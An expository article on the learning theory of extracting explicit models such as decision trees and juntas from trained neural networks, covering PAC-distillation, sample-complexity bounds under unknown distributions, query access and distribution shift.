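# Learning-theoretic limits of extracting explicit models from trained networks under distribution shift

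## What does it mean to extract an explicit model from a network, and how does that differ from learning one?

Model extraction is the task of replacing a trained neural network with an explicit model that behaves the same way. An explicit model is one whose rule a reader can follow directly, such as a decision tree, a finite automaton, a logical formula or a short program. A neural network computes its output through layers of weighted sums, and reading its weights, which can number in the millions or billions, does not show what rule it follows. People extract explicit models because a small model takes less computation to run, and because they can inspect it, question its rule and sometimes prove things about it.

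Learning theory is the mathematical study of how many examples and how much computation it takes to infer a rule from data. Extraction is a slightly unusual case because we already have the rule, in the form of a trained network, but cannot read it. Machine learning researchers usually call this task distillation. Its central framework comes from *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024), which defines "PAC-distillation" by adding one input, the trained network, to the 1984 definition of PAC learning. Distribution shift complicates extraction further, because the inputs on which people use a model often differ from those used to make it.

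Suppose a network takes 100 yes/no values, x1 to x100, such as the answers on a long application form, and outputs a single yes or no. Unknown to its owner, it has learned to compute a decision tree that uses only three of the answers. The tree first checks x17 and outputs no if x17 is no. If x17 is yes, it checks x42 and outputs yes if x42 is yes. If x42 is no, it outputs the value of x88. This network is the source network, and the tree is the explicit model that its owner would like to have.

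### Learning a classifier from examples

A classifier assigns a label to every possible input. The example network is a classifier with two labels and 2^100 possible inputs, about 10^30. Most of these forms will never arrive, and some arrive far more often than others. The input distribution, D, gives the probability of each. A hypothesis class is the set of classifiers a learning algorithm can choose from. Suppose the algorithm must choose a decision tree that uses at most three questions to classify any form. The tree has seven places for a question, with 100 candidates for each, and eight leaves that are either yes or no, so the class has at most 100^7 × 2^8 members, or roughly 2.6 × 10^16.

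Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, set out what became the standard account of learning in this setting, which later researchers named "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning. In its modern form an unknown function f labels the inputs. The learning algorithm receives n inputs, x₁ to xₙ, that come independently from D, together with their labels f(x₁) to f(xₙ). It returns a hypothesis g. The error of g is the chance that it mislabels a fresh input from the same distribution:

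error(g) = Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)], with x from D.

An algorithm PAC-learns a class of functions if, for every distribution D and every f in the class, the error of its answer is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that the definition tolerates a small error ε because an exactly correct answer could require the algorithm to see every rare corner case. It also tolerates a small probability of failure δ because the sample may be unrepresentative.

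For a finite class H, any hypothesis that agrees with all the labelled examples is good enough, provided there are at least (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) of them. With the trees above and both tolerances at one per cent, that is about 4,240 labelled forms out of 10^30 possible ones. So few are enough because each extra example rules out a share of the bad trees, which means the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the class size. For these 2.6 × 10^16 trees, that logarithm is about 38.

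Infinite classes need another measure of size, the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis). A class "shatters" a set of inputs if, for every way of labeling them yes or no, some function in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. A class is PAC-learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the number of examples needed to learn it grows in proportion to the VC dimension, up to a factor of log(1/ε).

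The three-question trees have a VC dimension of at most 54, since shattering 55 inputs would take 2^55 different functions and there are fewer trees than that. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) cites the known result that for networks built from the common ReLU unit, with W weights in L layers, the VC dimension grows roughly as W × L × log W. It also proves, for a simplified form of attention, that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, add only a logarithm of the input length. With a million weights in ten layers, W × L is already ten million. These are worst-case figures over all distributions, and trained networks routinely do well on far fewer examples. Still, the comparison shows why people train networks only when they don't know in advance that the rule is a small tree.

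### Handing over the network

In PAC learning, the labelling function f and the distribution D are both unknown, whereas in PAC-distillation only D is. The algorithm receives the inputs x₁ to xₙ and f, in whatever form it is written. For a neural network, that means the architecture and all the weights.

The formal definition involves two classes. The source class F contains the networks that might need extracting; in the example, all networks that compute some three-question tree. The explicit class G contains the models that the extraction may output; here, the three-question trees themselves. (The distillation literature says "target class" for G.) An algorithm A distils F into G with tolerances ε and δ, using n samples and time t, if for every distribution D and every network f in F it runs within time t and

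Pr[error(A(S, f)) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ,

where S is the sample of n inputs from D, and the error again counts disagreements with f on fresh inputs from D.

| | PAC learning | PAC-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | the distribution D and the function f | the distribution D |
| What the algorithm receives | inputs from D and their labels under f | inputs from D and f itself |
| What it returns | a hypothesis g from the hypothesis class | a model g from the explicit class |
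| Error | chance that g(x) ≠ f(x) for x from D | the same |

Distillation is therefore never harder than learning, because anyone who has the network can run it on the sampled inputs to get the labelled sample that a PAC learner expects. If some algorithm learns the functions in F with hypotheses from G, the same algorithm distils F into G with the same number of samples, plus n runs of the network. Le and Weber (2026), in *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*, call PAC-distillation a relaxation of PAC learning for this reason. Labelling inputs with the network is also useful in practice, because it is nearly free, while paying people to label them is expensive. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) recommends it for trees, which tend to need more data than networks do, because a network given plenty of unlabelled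 inputs can produce a much larger labelled set than the one it learned from.

Distillation is trivial when F and G are the same class, because the algorithm can return the f it received. Learning has no such shortcut, and the case of equal classes, known as proper learning, is a central one there. The example network and the three-question tree give the same output on all 10^30 forms, so they are the same function and differ only in how they are written down. Extraction is therefore a task only because G restricts the form of the answer. If G admitted arbitrary programs, the algorithm could return the network itself, written as a program.

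When the network and the extracted model belong to different classes, one obstacle is the computation needed to convert the weights into a tree, even though the weights fully determine the function. A network with 1,000 units in its first layer has 100,000 input weights, and in general none of them is zero. The effects of the 97 irrelevant answers cancel in later layers or never push a unit past its threshold, and nothing in the list of weights identifies x17 as relevant. There are too many possible forms to run the network on all of them. The owner could instead label a sample and search for the best tree, splitting on each candidate question in turn and solving the two halves separately. That search grows as 200^r for trees of depth r. At depth three this is eight million combinations, which a laptop handles easily, but at depth ten it is about 10^23. Whether a better method exists depends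 heavily on what the algorithm can access, and the general problem is NP-hard for an algorithm that can only run the network.

The other obstacle is statistical and comes from the distribution. It does not arise in the example as it stands, because with unlimited computing power one could compare every tree with the network on every form and find the exact match without a sample. But suppose the owner wants a tree that checks at most two answers on any form. No such tree reproduces the network. Among the best candidates are "accept if x17", "accept if x17 and x42" and "accept if x17 and x88", and each of these is wrong on exactly one of the eight combinations of the three answers that matter. The rule "accept if x17" fails on forms where x17 holds and neither of the others does. The rule "accept if x17 and x42" fails on forms with x17 and x88 but without x42. Which of these two rules is the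 better summary depends on which of those forms is rarer under D, and even someone with complete knowledge of the network needs a sample from D to find that out.

This situation has its own definition. In agnostic distillation the algorithm need not achieve a small error in absolute terms. It must come within ε of the best model that G has to offer:

Pr[error(A(S, f)) − min error(g) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ,

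where the minimum runs over all g in G. Most real extraction is of this kind, since hardly anyone expects a large network to coincide with a readable tree. Ben-David and Ben-David had studied nearly the same problem in *Learning a Classifier when the Labeling Is Known* (2011). In their model the learner knows the correct label of every input and lacks only the distribution, and they treat the problem as a measure of how much information the inputs carry without their labels. Boix-Adserà's definition is the broader one: it allows any source class F, and their model is the special case in which F contains every possible labelling. How many samples the exact and the agnostic versions need differs sharply, and in some agnostic cases no finite number is enough.

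### Three grades of access

In PAC-distillation, the algorithm receives the entire network, but it may not use all of it, and in practice people often have less access. A customer who reaches a model through a web interface can only run it. Learning theory has distinguished between kinds of access from the start. Valiant's learner could call two routines: EXAMPLES, which returned random inputs that the rule accepts, and ORACLE, which indicated whether the rule accepts an input the learner chose.

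With random samples alone, extraction is ordinary learning. The algorithm sees only inputs drawn from D, labelled with the network's outputs, so it can miss rare cases. If forms with x17 and x88 but without x42 make up one in 10,000, a sample of 4,240 forms contains none of them about two times in three, and the algorithm may miss the branch of the tree that tests x88. The PAC guarantee allows this, because an error on one form in 10,000 is far below the one per cent tolerance.

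Query access means that the algorithm can run the network on any input and see the output, but cannot see inside. This lets it find even dependences that rarely show up in the data. Given one form that the network accepts and one that it rejects, the algorithm changes half of the answers in which they differ, runs the network, keeps the half of the difference in which the output still flips, and repeats. After at most seven runs, a single answer remains, and the output depends on it. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies this type of question, the membership query, alongside stronger ones such as the equivalence query, which checks whether a proposed model is right everywhere and returns a counterexample if it is not. Running a network answers a membership query but not an equivalence query, so methods that rely on equivalence queries have to approximate the answers by testing.

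Full access adds the network's weights and its activations, the values that its internal units take on a given input. Valiant's argument from cryptography shows that this access can provide something queries cannot. Suppose a network computes an encryption function with a fixed secret key that stays secure even against an attacker who chooses messages and sees them encrypted. Then no feasible procedure can work out a program for the function, or for an approximation to it, from queries, so queries will not yield an explicit model of any class. Someone with the weights already has a program, namely the network. But the argument does not show that the weights make the function readable, and it concerns functions designed to resist analysis, which networks trained on ordinary data presumably do not compute. Those networks may have the linear representation property, meaning that the intermediate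 steps of the explicit model are already present in the activations as simple weighted sums. Boix-Adserà's fast extraction of decision trees depends on this property.

### Where the idea comes from

Researchers were extracting rules from networks long before anyone called it distillation. Work from the late 1980s and early 1990s mostly analyzed networks unit by unit, often under assumptions about their architecture or training. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, proposed treating the network as a black box and extraction as a learning problem, in which the target is the network's function and the learner can query the network. Their algorithm, TREPAN, grows a decision tree from the root, expanding at each step the node with the most potential to increase the tree's agreement with the network. It judges this by how many inputs reach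 the node and how often the tree and network disagree there. Conventional tree learners run short of data near the bottom of the tree, where few training examples reach. TREPAN instead generates new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path and runs the network on them, so that each split is based on at least 1,000 instances. It samples each feature separately, according to that feature's frequencies in the training data. This loses any correlations between features that the path does not already fix, so the generated inputs may not resemble real ones, and the problem of an unknown input distribution was already present in this early work.

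A separate tradition aimed to reduce computation. *Model compression* (Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006) compressed ensembles of hundreds or thousands of classifiers into smaller, faster models, so that they could run on hardware as limited as hearing aids. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) built on that work and popularised the term distillation. In both papers, the smaller model could be as opaque as the original. PAC-distillation covers both traditions, because its definition allows G to contain either small networks or readable trees.

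### Fidelity and correctness

The two traditions leave open whether a good extracted model should agree with the network (fidelity) or with the truth about the world (correctness). Suppose the office that processes the forms should also reject anyone who answered yes to x5, but the network never learned this. A tree with perfect fidelity repeats the mistake. That is a defect for someone who wants to process forms, but an auditor who wants to know what the network does needs the mistake kept, because a tree that corrected it would mislead them.

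PAC-distillation measures only fidelity. In PAC learning f normally stands for the truth, but here it stands for the network, so the truth does not appear in the definition. Fidelity still limits the explicit model's error. Whenever the explicit model errs, either the network errs too or the two disagree, so its error rate is at most the network's error rate plus the rate of disagreement.

Craven and Shavlik measured both on held-out data. On a set of 303 heart-disease cases, the networks were right 84.5% of the time and the extracted trees 81.8%, and tree and network agreed on 94.1% of cases. The bound just given would have allowed the trees' accuracy to fall to 78.6%. C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns trees directly from the data, reached 71.0%. The three-point gap between networks and extracted trees is only about nine patients, but the extracted trees' advantage over C4.5 was statistically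 significant. This suggests that training a network first can help even someone who only wants a tree.

On promoters, stretches of DNA that switch genes on, their trees agreed with the truth more often (87.6%) than with the network (85.7%), while the network was right 90.6% of the time. Because there are only two labels, these averages imply that the network was wrong and the tree right on between 5% and 6% of test cases, which is more than half of the network's errors. On nearly 9% of cases, the tree was wrong and the network right. The tree is therefore a reasonably good predictor of promoters but a poor guide to the network's mistakes. Other researchers have reported extracted rules that are more accurate than the network on unseen data. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* places such work in a category that the computer scientist Zhou named rule extraction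 "using" neural networks, in which accuracy is the main measure and the network is a means of obtaining accurate rules.

Fidelity and correctness are each measured as a percentage of inputs from some distribution, so neither measures performance on any other distribution. PAC learning has the same limitation because it tests the hypothesis on the distribution that supplied the examples. Servedio illustrates this limitation with an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rainforest. PAC-distillation also assumes a fixed distribution. Its definition requires success for every distribution D, but this doesn't guarantee robustness to distribution shift because D is the same during extraction and afterwards.

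In the example, suppose x42 and x88 always agree on the forms available for extraction because of a quirk in who applied that year. The tree "accept if x17 and x42" then has 100% fidelity, so it is a perfect extraction by the definition. The next year the quirk disappears, and 30% of forms have x17 and x88 without x42. The network accepts all of these forms and the tree rejects them, so fidelity drops to 70% although neither model has changed. Boix-Adserà lists extending the definition to cover this case as an open problem.

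## How many examples does extraction need when the distribution is unknown?

If we ignore computational limits, the owner of a network lacks only knowledge of the input distribution D, so unlabelled inputs drawn from D are the only data worth collecting. The number needed depends on whether the explicit class G can match the network arbitrarily closely. If it can, about 300 inputs are enough for 1% error with 95% confidence, however complicated the network and the class. If it cannot, the number may grow in proportion to the number of possible inputs, and for some classes no finite number is enough.

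### When the explicit class can match the network

Boix-Adserà calls a source class F "perfectly distillable" into G if, for every ε and δ above zero, some algorithm distils F into G within those tolerances from a finite sample. G must stay fixed as the tolerances shrink, so the definition excludes cases where each gain in accuracy requires a larger tree or circuit.

On a finite input space, this condition requires G to contain a model that agrees with the network on every input. Distillation must work for every distribution, including the uniform one, which gives each of the N possible inputs probability 1/N. The algorithm succeeds with positive probability when ε is 1/(2N), so G must contain a model g whose error is at most 1/(2N). A single disagreement between g and the network would make the error at least 1/N, so g agrees with the network on every input. The algorithm can therefore return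 g without looking at a sample.

The earlier example has a finite space of 2^100 possible application forms. The class of three-question trees contains the network's function, so extraction into that class requires no samples. The class of two-question trees does not contain the function, regardless of how much data is available.

Texts with no length limit form a countably infinite input space, meaning that its members can be listed one after another. On such a space, perfect distillation no longer implies that G contains the network's function. For example, suppose the inputs are the positive whole numbers and the network rejects all of them. Let G consist of the rules g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on, where gᵢ rejects every number up to i and accepts every number above it. None of these rules equals the network. Yet for any distribution and any tolerance, the error of gᵢ is within the tolerance once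 i is large enough, because the total probability of the numbers above i approaches zero as i grows.

The general algorithm works the same way:

1. Write the input space as a growing chain of finite sets X₁ ⊆ X₂ ⊆ X₃ and so on, which together cover everything.
2. For each set Xₘ, pick a model gₘ in G that agrees with the network on all of Xₘ. The argument for finite spaces guarantees that one exists.
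3. Draw n inputs from D, find the smallest set in the chain that contains them all, and return the model for that set.

The returned model can err only outside its set, so it fails only if more than ε of the probability lies out there. Consider the largest set in the chain that leaves out more than ε. The algorithm fails only if every one of the n inputs falls inside that set, which happens with probability below (1 − ε)^n. That is at most δ when

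n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε.

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 300 examples, regardless of F and G. The bound holds even when G is too rich to learn from any finite sample of labelled examples, because the algorithm uses the data only to find how far out the distribution reaches. At the same tolerances, learning a three-question tree from labelled forms takes about 4,080 examples.

The whole-number example shows that no algorithm can do much better in general. Suppose an algorithm receives a sample of n copies of the number 1. It has to return some gᵢ, perhaps at random. Choose a number M so large that the algorithm almost never returns a gᵢ with i ≥ M on this sample. Then let D put slightly more than ε of its probability on M and the rest on 1. With probability of about (1 − ε)^n, the sample contains only 1s, the algorithm almost certainly returns a rule that accepts M, and the error exceeds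 ε. So (1 − ε)^n must be at most δ. At the tolerances above, this requires at least 299 examples, which is also enough for the chain algorithm.

Knowing the function but not the distribution can therefore turn an impossible learning problem into one that takes 300 unlabelled inputs. *Proper Learnability and the Role of Unlabeled Data* (2025) studies the opposite case, where the learner knows the distribution but lacks the labels. This helps much less, since the worst-case sample size shrinks by at most a logarithmic factor.

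The theorem gives no guarantee about running time. Step 2 requires a model that matches the network on an entire finite set, and finding one may be infeasible in practice. The theorem also applies only to explicit classes that can match the network, and a class of small, readable trees rarely can.

### When it cannot

Agnostic distillation, where the algorithm only has to come close to the best model in G, can still require many examples. Boix-Adserà proves this with a construction in which the network outputs 0 on every input.

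The input space consists of m pairs of inputs. Every rule in G outputs 1 on exactly one member of each pair and 0 on the other, and G contains all 2^m ways of choosing. So every rule disagrees with the network once in each pair, and the rules differ only in where they put those mistakes. The distribution makes one input in each pair slightly rarer, with probability (1 − α)/(2m) against (1 + α)/(2m) for its partner. The best rule puts all its mistakes on the rarer inputs. If a rule puts a fraction w of them on the commoner inputs, then

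error = (1 − α)/2 + αw.

The algorithm cannot tell from the network which input of a pair is rarer, so it has to work this out from the sample, separately for each pair. This is like detecting a slight bias in a coin, which takes around 1/α² tosses. Since n samples spread over m pairs leave about n/m for each, the algorithm needs n to be of order m/α², or m/ε² when α is a fixed multiple of ε.

The theorem puts the bound at m/(20,000 ε²) samples, for any ε up to 1/100 and any δ up to 1/2. The proof does not reach that far. It starts from an average: some choice of rarer inputs leaves the algorithm with an expected excess error, over the best rule, of at least αΦ, where

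Φ = ¼ (1 − √(1 − exp(−(n/m + 1) α²/(1 − α²)))).

The proof then sets α = 70ε. With n at the stated bound, Φ is at least 0.03, so the average excess is at least 2.1ε. Because the excess can be as high as 70ε, rare large failures could produce this average, so it guarantees only that the excess reaches ε with probability at least 1/70. The proof therefore covers δ below 1/70, which applies to an owner who wants more than 98.6% confidence.

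The claim is false at δ = 1/2 when there is a single pair (m = 1). An owner who tosses a coin picks the better rule half the time without any samples, but the theorem's lower bound is 50 samples at ε = 0.001. The bound of m/(20,000 ε²) does hold at the usual tolerances, δ = 0.05 or 0.1. Setting α = 20ε in the same estimate raises Φ to 0.188 and the average excess to 3.8ε. Since the excess is at most 20ε, it is above ε with probability greater than 13%, which is larger than either δ.

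Despite the factor of 20,000, the bound is m/2 at ε = 0.01, which is a quarter of the input space. If each pair is two application forms that differ only in x100, there are 2^99 pairs and the owner needs about 3 × 10^29 forms. Because m is arbitrary, no finite sample size is enough for an input space with infinitely many pairs.

The explicit classes people want are much smaller than this one. There are at most 100³ × 2⁴, or 16 million, two-question trees over 100 answers. The standard bound on the number of examples needed to pick a near-best member of a finite class G is (2/ε²) ln(2|G|/δ), which comes to about 406,000 forms at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The owner can label the forms by running the network, but still has to find 406,000 real ones.

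### Zero, 1/ε or 1/ε²

The increase from 300 to 406,000 comes mostly from the extra factor of 1/ε. In Ben-David and Ben-David's known-labelling model, where the labelling can be anything, *Learning a Classifier when the Labeling Is Known* proves that the number of samples for every learnable class is zero, proportional to 1/ε, or at least of order 1/ε².

Each case has a simple example. If G contains every labelling of a finite input space, it contains the true one and the learner needs no data. If the inputs are the whole numbers and G contains every rule that accepts only finitely many of them, then G can match any labelling on any finite set. The chain argument applies, so about 1/ε samples are enough, and if the true labelling accepts every number, about that many are also necessary. For the case that needs the most samples, take two inputs a and b and let G contain only "accept both"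 and "reject both". If the true labelling accepts a and rejects b, each rule makes one mistake, and the learner has to find out which of the two inputs is rarer.

Small readable classes are among those that need more examples, at least for the worst network. A class G with finite VC dimension cannot produce every labelling of a large set of inputs. Among the inputs on which models in G differ, take a smallest set with a labelling that no model in G produces, and suppose the network produces it. Every model in G then makes at least one mistake on the set. Because the set is as small as possible, for each input in it some model errs on that input and no other in the set. Choosing the best model therefore means finding the rarest input, which is the coin problem again.

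A follow-up, *The sample complexity of agnostic learning under deterministic labels* (Ben-David and Urner, 2014), shows that part of the need for examples comes from requiring a readable answer. It studies learners that do not know the labels but can rely on each input having a fixed one. For some classes of VC dimension d, a learner needs roughly d/ε examples if it may output a function from outside the class, but on the order of d/ε² if it must output one from inside the class, as extraction always must. At one per cent error, the difference is a factor of about 100.

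### Discarding models that are never best

The paired construction requires many examples because every rule in it is the best one for some distribution. In other classes, many models are never worth choosing. If model g errs only on inputs where model h also errs, g is at least as good as h under every distribution, and the owner can discard h before seeing any data. Boix-Adserà calls the remaining models the Pareto frontier. Knowledge of the network makes this possible, because a learner without the labels cannot tell whether one model's errors include all of another's.

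Among the two-question trees that ask only about x17, x42 and x88, five are wrong on just one combination of the three answers, and that combination is different for each: "accept if x17", "accept if x17 and x42", "accept if x17 and x88", the tree that outputs x17 when x42 is yes and x88 otherwise, and that same tree with x42 and x88 exchanged. Every other tree that asks only about these three variables is wrong on at least one of those five combinations, so under any distribution one of the five trees is at least as accurate.

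Boix-Adserà measures the frontier by the VC dimension of its error patterns, the sets of inputs on which its models disagree with the network. Write P for the result (the largest value over all networks in F). Agnostic distillation then takes at most

(C/ε²)(P + ln(1/δ))

samples, where C is a constant. For the five trees P is 1, since no two of them share a bad combination. The full set of two-question trees over the same answers has a VC dimension of at least 4. In the paired construction nothing can be struck off, and P equals m.

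P does not also give a lower bound, so it does not do for agnostic distillation what the VC dimension does for learning. In the counterexample, the network outputs 0 everywhere and the inputs form three infinite rows of numbered places. The first group of models contains, for each finite non-empty set S of numbers, a model that errs on the places in S in row one and on a single place in row two that belongs to S alone. The places in row two ensure that no model's mistakes contain another's, so none can be discarded, and the patterns in row one have infinite VC dimension. Each model in the second group errs on one place in row three and nowhere else.

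The owner can ignore the first group completely. Picking a model from the second group at random, among the first 1/(εδ) places, gives an expected error of at most εδ, and so an error above ε with probability of at most δ. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 that means choosing among 2,000 models without a single sample, although P is infinite. (The construction as printed pairs every S with every place in row two. Some models then do dominate others, and P falls to 2. Giving each S its own place repairs it.)

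### Why no VC-like dimension settles the agnostic case

Fan Chen and Sasha Rakhlin pointed out to Boix-Adserà that a known result is an obstacle to finding a better measure than P. Each model g in G has an agreement set, the inputs on which g agrees with the network. Agnostic distillation requires finding a model whose agreement set has nearly the highest probability under the unknown D. This is an instance of the EMX problem, which is to find a set of near-maximal probability in a given family, using a sample from an unknown distribution. Conversely, any family of sets becomes a distillation problem if the network accepts every input and each explicit model accepts exactly the inputs in one set of the family.

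In *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms*, Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2017) studied the family of all finite subsets of the real line, for distributions that put all their probability on countably many points. In distillation terms, the network accepts every real number and the explicit model is a finite list of accepted numbers. For each such distribution, some finite list captures nearly all the probability, so the only difficulty is finding one from a sample.

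The question can be restated as a game. Alice receives a finite set S of points and sends Bob a few of them. Bob answers with a finite set, which must contain all of S. If the points are whole numbers, Alice sends the largest, and Bob answers with every whole number up to it. If the points come from a larger infinite set, she has to send more.

The game captures learning because a learner that succeeds with d samples when ε and δ are both 1/3 lets Alice send at most 3d/2 points. She discards points of S one at a time, as long as Bob could recover the discarded point by running the learner on those that remain. If she got stuck with more than 3d/2 points, then under the uniform distribution on them, the learner would receive at most d of the points and its answer would contain none of the others. The answer would cover less than two thirds of the probability, which contradicts the learner's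 success.

The number of points Alice needs depends on the size of the infinite set. The size of the set of whole numbers is ℵ₀, the next larger infinite size is ℵ₁, and so on, and ℵ_ω is the first size larger than all of these. k points are enough for her exactly when the set is smaller than ℵₖ. The finite subsets of the real line are therefore learnable exactly when the real line is smaller than ℵ_ω. The standard axioms of mathematics, known as ZFC, neither prove nor refute that it is, so they do not determine whether the learning problem has a solution. This does not depend on computing power, because the learner can be any function. *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms* (Taylor, 2019) uses "undecidable" only for questions that no Turing machine can answer in finite time, and calls this result "independence".

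Ben-David and colleagues say that a dimension has finite character if finitely many inputs and finitely many members of a class are enough to prove that the class has dimension at least d. VC dimension has this property, because a shattered set and the functions that shatter it are enough, and so do the other dimensions in common use. A dimension of finite character has the same value in any two models of set theory (mathematical universes that satisfy ZFC) with the same real numbers, because they also have the same finite sets of reals. But two such models can differ on how large the real line is, so that a fixed number of samples is enough in one and no finite number is enough in the other. Therefore no dimension of finite character can characterise EMX or agnostic distillation.

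The game also shows that the 300-sample theorem needs its assumption of countably many inputs. At ε = δ = 1/3, the theorem's formula gives four samples. If four were enough without that assumption, Alice could succeed with six points, which is impossible on a set of size ℵ₆. On that set, perfect distillation into finite lists is still possible but takes at least five samples, and the minimum keeps rising as the sets get larger.

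It is doubtful that this matters much for extraction. The proof depends on an uncountable input space, but computers receive only finite strings, so real input spaces are countable. It leaves open whether some VC-like quantity could characterise agnostic distillation on countable spaces. There is a partial precedent in a related problem, learning from positive examples alone with a deterministic learner that must choose a hypothesis from the class. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, found that three combinatorial conditions characterise learnability on every domain smaller than ℵ_ω, including every countable one, but not on sufficiently large domains. However, two of the three conditions do not appear to have finite character.

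### Sample bounds for trees extracted from language models

These subtleties don't arise for a finite class of trees, and one can calculate a sample size in advance. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) did this in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* for four language models, the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. They gave each model sentences of the form "___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer" and recorded whether it scored "she" or "he" higher in the blank. Five birth periods, nine locations and eight occupations make 360 sentences, each of which they encoded as 22 yes/no features.

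Their algorithm, TREPAC, draws sentences, labels them by querying the model, and grows a tree one split at a time. It stops when the tree reaches a size limit or misclassifies at most k of the training sentences. To set the sample size they extended the usual bound for finite classes to allow for those k mistakes. The extended bound is

k + (1/ε) ln(|H|(k + 1)/(δ ε^k)),

where H is the set of trees under consideration. For k = 0 this is the standard bound for learning. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1 the sample sizes are:

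| Questions in the tree | k = 0 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 132 | 187 | 235 | 282 |
| 6 | 209 | 263 | 311 | 358 |
| 10 | 265 | 319 | 367 | 414 |
| 18 | 329 | 384 | 432 | 479 |

The trees' training error stayed below 0.2 for all four models. Trees with 18 questions reproduced the model's choice on every training sentence, and trees with ten differed from it on at most five. Occupation mattered most. Among the most frequent rules, "nurse, therefore female" made up half and "industrialist, therefore male" another 18%. Querying a model took 85 to 510 seconds, and growing the trees took almost no time.

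The guarantee is weaker than the table suggests. An error of 0.2 allows the tree to contradict the model on one sentence in five. The study counts n^22 trees with n questions, whereas a direct count multiplies the number of possible tree shapes by 22 choices for each question and two for each leaf. With k = 0, the direct count requires 80 sentences for trees with three questions, fewer than the study used, and about 455 for trees with 18 questions, more than it used. The proof for k above zero also omits the number of ways to choose which sentences the tree gets wrong. With that factor included, the bound on the failure probability for 18 questions, 15 mistakes and 479 sentences exceeds 1 even with the study's count of trees, so it guarantees nothing.

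There are also only 360 sentences in total, fewer than several of the sample sizes. As a check, Ozaki and colleagues therefore ran each model on all of them and computed the tree's true error exactly. That would be impractical for a larger template, but a smaller test is possible. The original sample has to be large because it is used both to select the tree and to verify it. If the owner fixes the tree first and then draws fresh sentences, the guarantee has to cover only that tree, and the required number falls to ln(1/δ)/ε. At these tolerances, 12 fresh sentences are enough if the tree and the model agree on all of them.

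## How hard is extraction when the network can only be queried?

The sample sizes above do not account for the computation needed to find the explicit model, which has to be found from the network's outputs when the network can only be queried. How long this takes depends mainly on the class of explicit models. Functions that depend on a few input variables are easy to extract. Finding a small decision tree is NP-hard in the worst case, even with access to the weights. Finite automata are easy to extract if a proposed automaton can be checked exactly against the network, but an exact check is usually infeasible, and a check by sampling can miss inputs on which the two disagree.

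### Functions of a few inputs

A k-junta is a function of d yes/no inputs that depends on only k of them. The example network is a 3-junta with d = 100 inputs, since only x17, x42 and x88 affect its output. Extracting a junta means finding the k relevant inputs and then writing down a truth table, which gives the output for each of the 2^k combinations of their values.

Finding the k inputs that a function depends on is hard from random labelled examples. Brute force tries every set of k inputs and checks whether some function of them fits the examples. With 100 inputs, there are 161,700 sets for k = 3 and about 1.7 × 10^13 for k = 10. Parities show why faster methods are hard to find. The parity of k yes/no inputs is yes when an odd number of them are yes. If the inputs are uniformly random, any k − 1 of the relevant ones carry no information about the output, so finding some of them doesn't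 help to find the rest.

Boix-Adserà cites a conjecture that learning a k-junta from noisy data takes at least on the order of d^k steps, which is too strong if taken literally. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026) lists an algorithm by Gregory Valiant that handles noisy labels in about d^(0.8k) steps. For noiseless, uniformly random examples, *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) gives the best known time as about d^(0.6k). In both cases the exponent still grows in proportion to k, and for arbitrary distributions, according to Servedio, no known algorithm beats brute force.

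Queries remove k from the exponent because they allow the search by halving described earlier. The example network accepts a form that answers yes to everything and rejects one that answers no to everything. The search switches answers 1 to m of the all-yes form to no and runs the network on the changed form. With m = 50 the network rejects, so the output must flip somewhere in the first 50 answers. With m = 25 it rejects again, and with m = 13 it accepts, so the flip is among answers 14 to 25. Four more runs, with m = 19, 16, 18 and 17, narrow this down to x17.

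Repeating the search on the other 99 answers with x17 held at yes finds the next input, x88. The output flips there because the network accepts as long as either x42 or x88 is yes. A third search, with x17 held at yes and x88 at no, finds x42. Eight more runs fill in the truth table, bringing the total to about 30.

Since the starting pair of forms generally isn't known in advance, one can look for it by trying random forms. A non-constant function of k inputs gives its rarer output with probability at least 1/2^k on a uniformly random input. Boix-Adserà uses an earlier result on query learning to estimate a total of about k log d + 2^k log(1/δ) runs. For k = 10 and 95% confidence, that is roughly 70 runs for the halving and 3,000 for the random search.

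The method works without a sample from D only if the network computes the junta on every input, including the half-and-half forms that the search produces. A trained network may follow the rule only on forms like those in its training data. On other forms its output may flip for unrelated reasons, and the search then returns an input that has no bearing on real cases.

### Trees from examples and from queries

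A decision tree with s leaves can check up to s − 1 different inputs. One with 100 leaves may depend on 99 inputs, and nobody can fill in a truth table with 2^99 rows. Learning theorists therefore measure the cost of finding a tree by its number of leaves. (The example tree has four.)

Ehrenfeucht and Haussler published the standard algorithm for random examples in 1989. In a tree with s leaves, one of the two branches below the root has at most s/2, so the algorithm tries each of the d inputs as the root and looks for a branch with at most s/2 leaves that fits the examples on one side. When it finds one, it keeps that root and moves on to the other side, where the limit is still s leaves but one fewer input remains. The limit can halve only log₂ s times, so the nested searches take about d^(log s) steps.

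This works for every input distribution. However, the algorithm keeps the first root that works, which may not be the best one, so the tree it returns can also have on the order of d^(log s) leaves. With d = 100 and s = 16, that allows about 100 million leaves where 16 would do, so the tree may predict well but be far too large for anyone to read.

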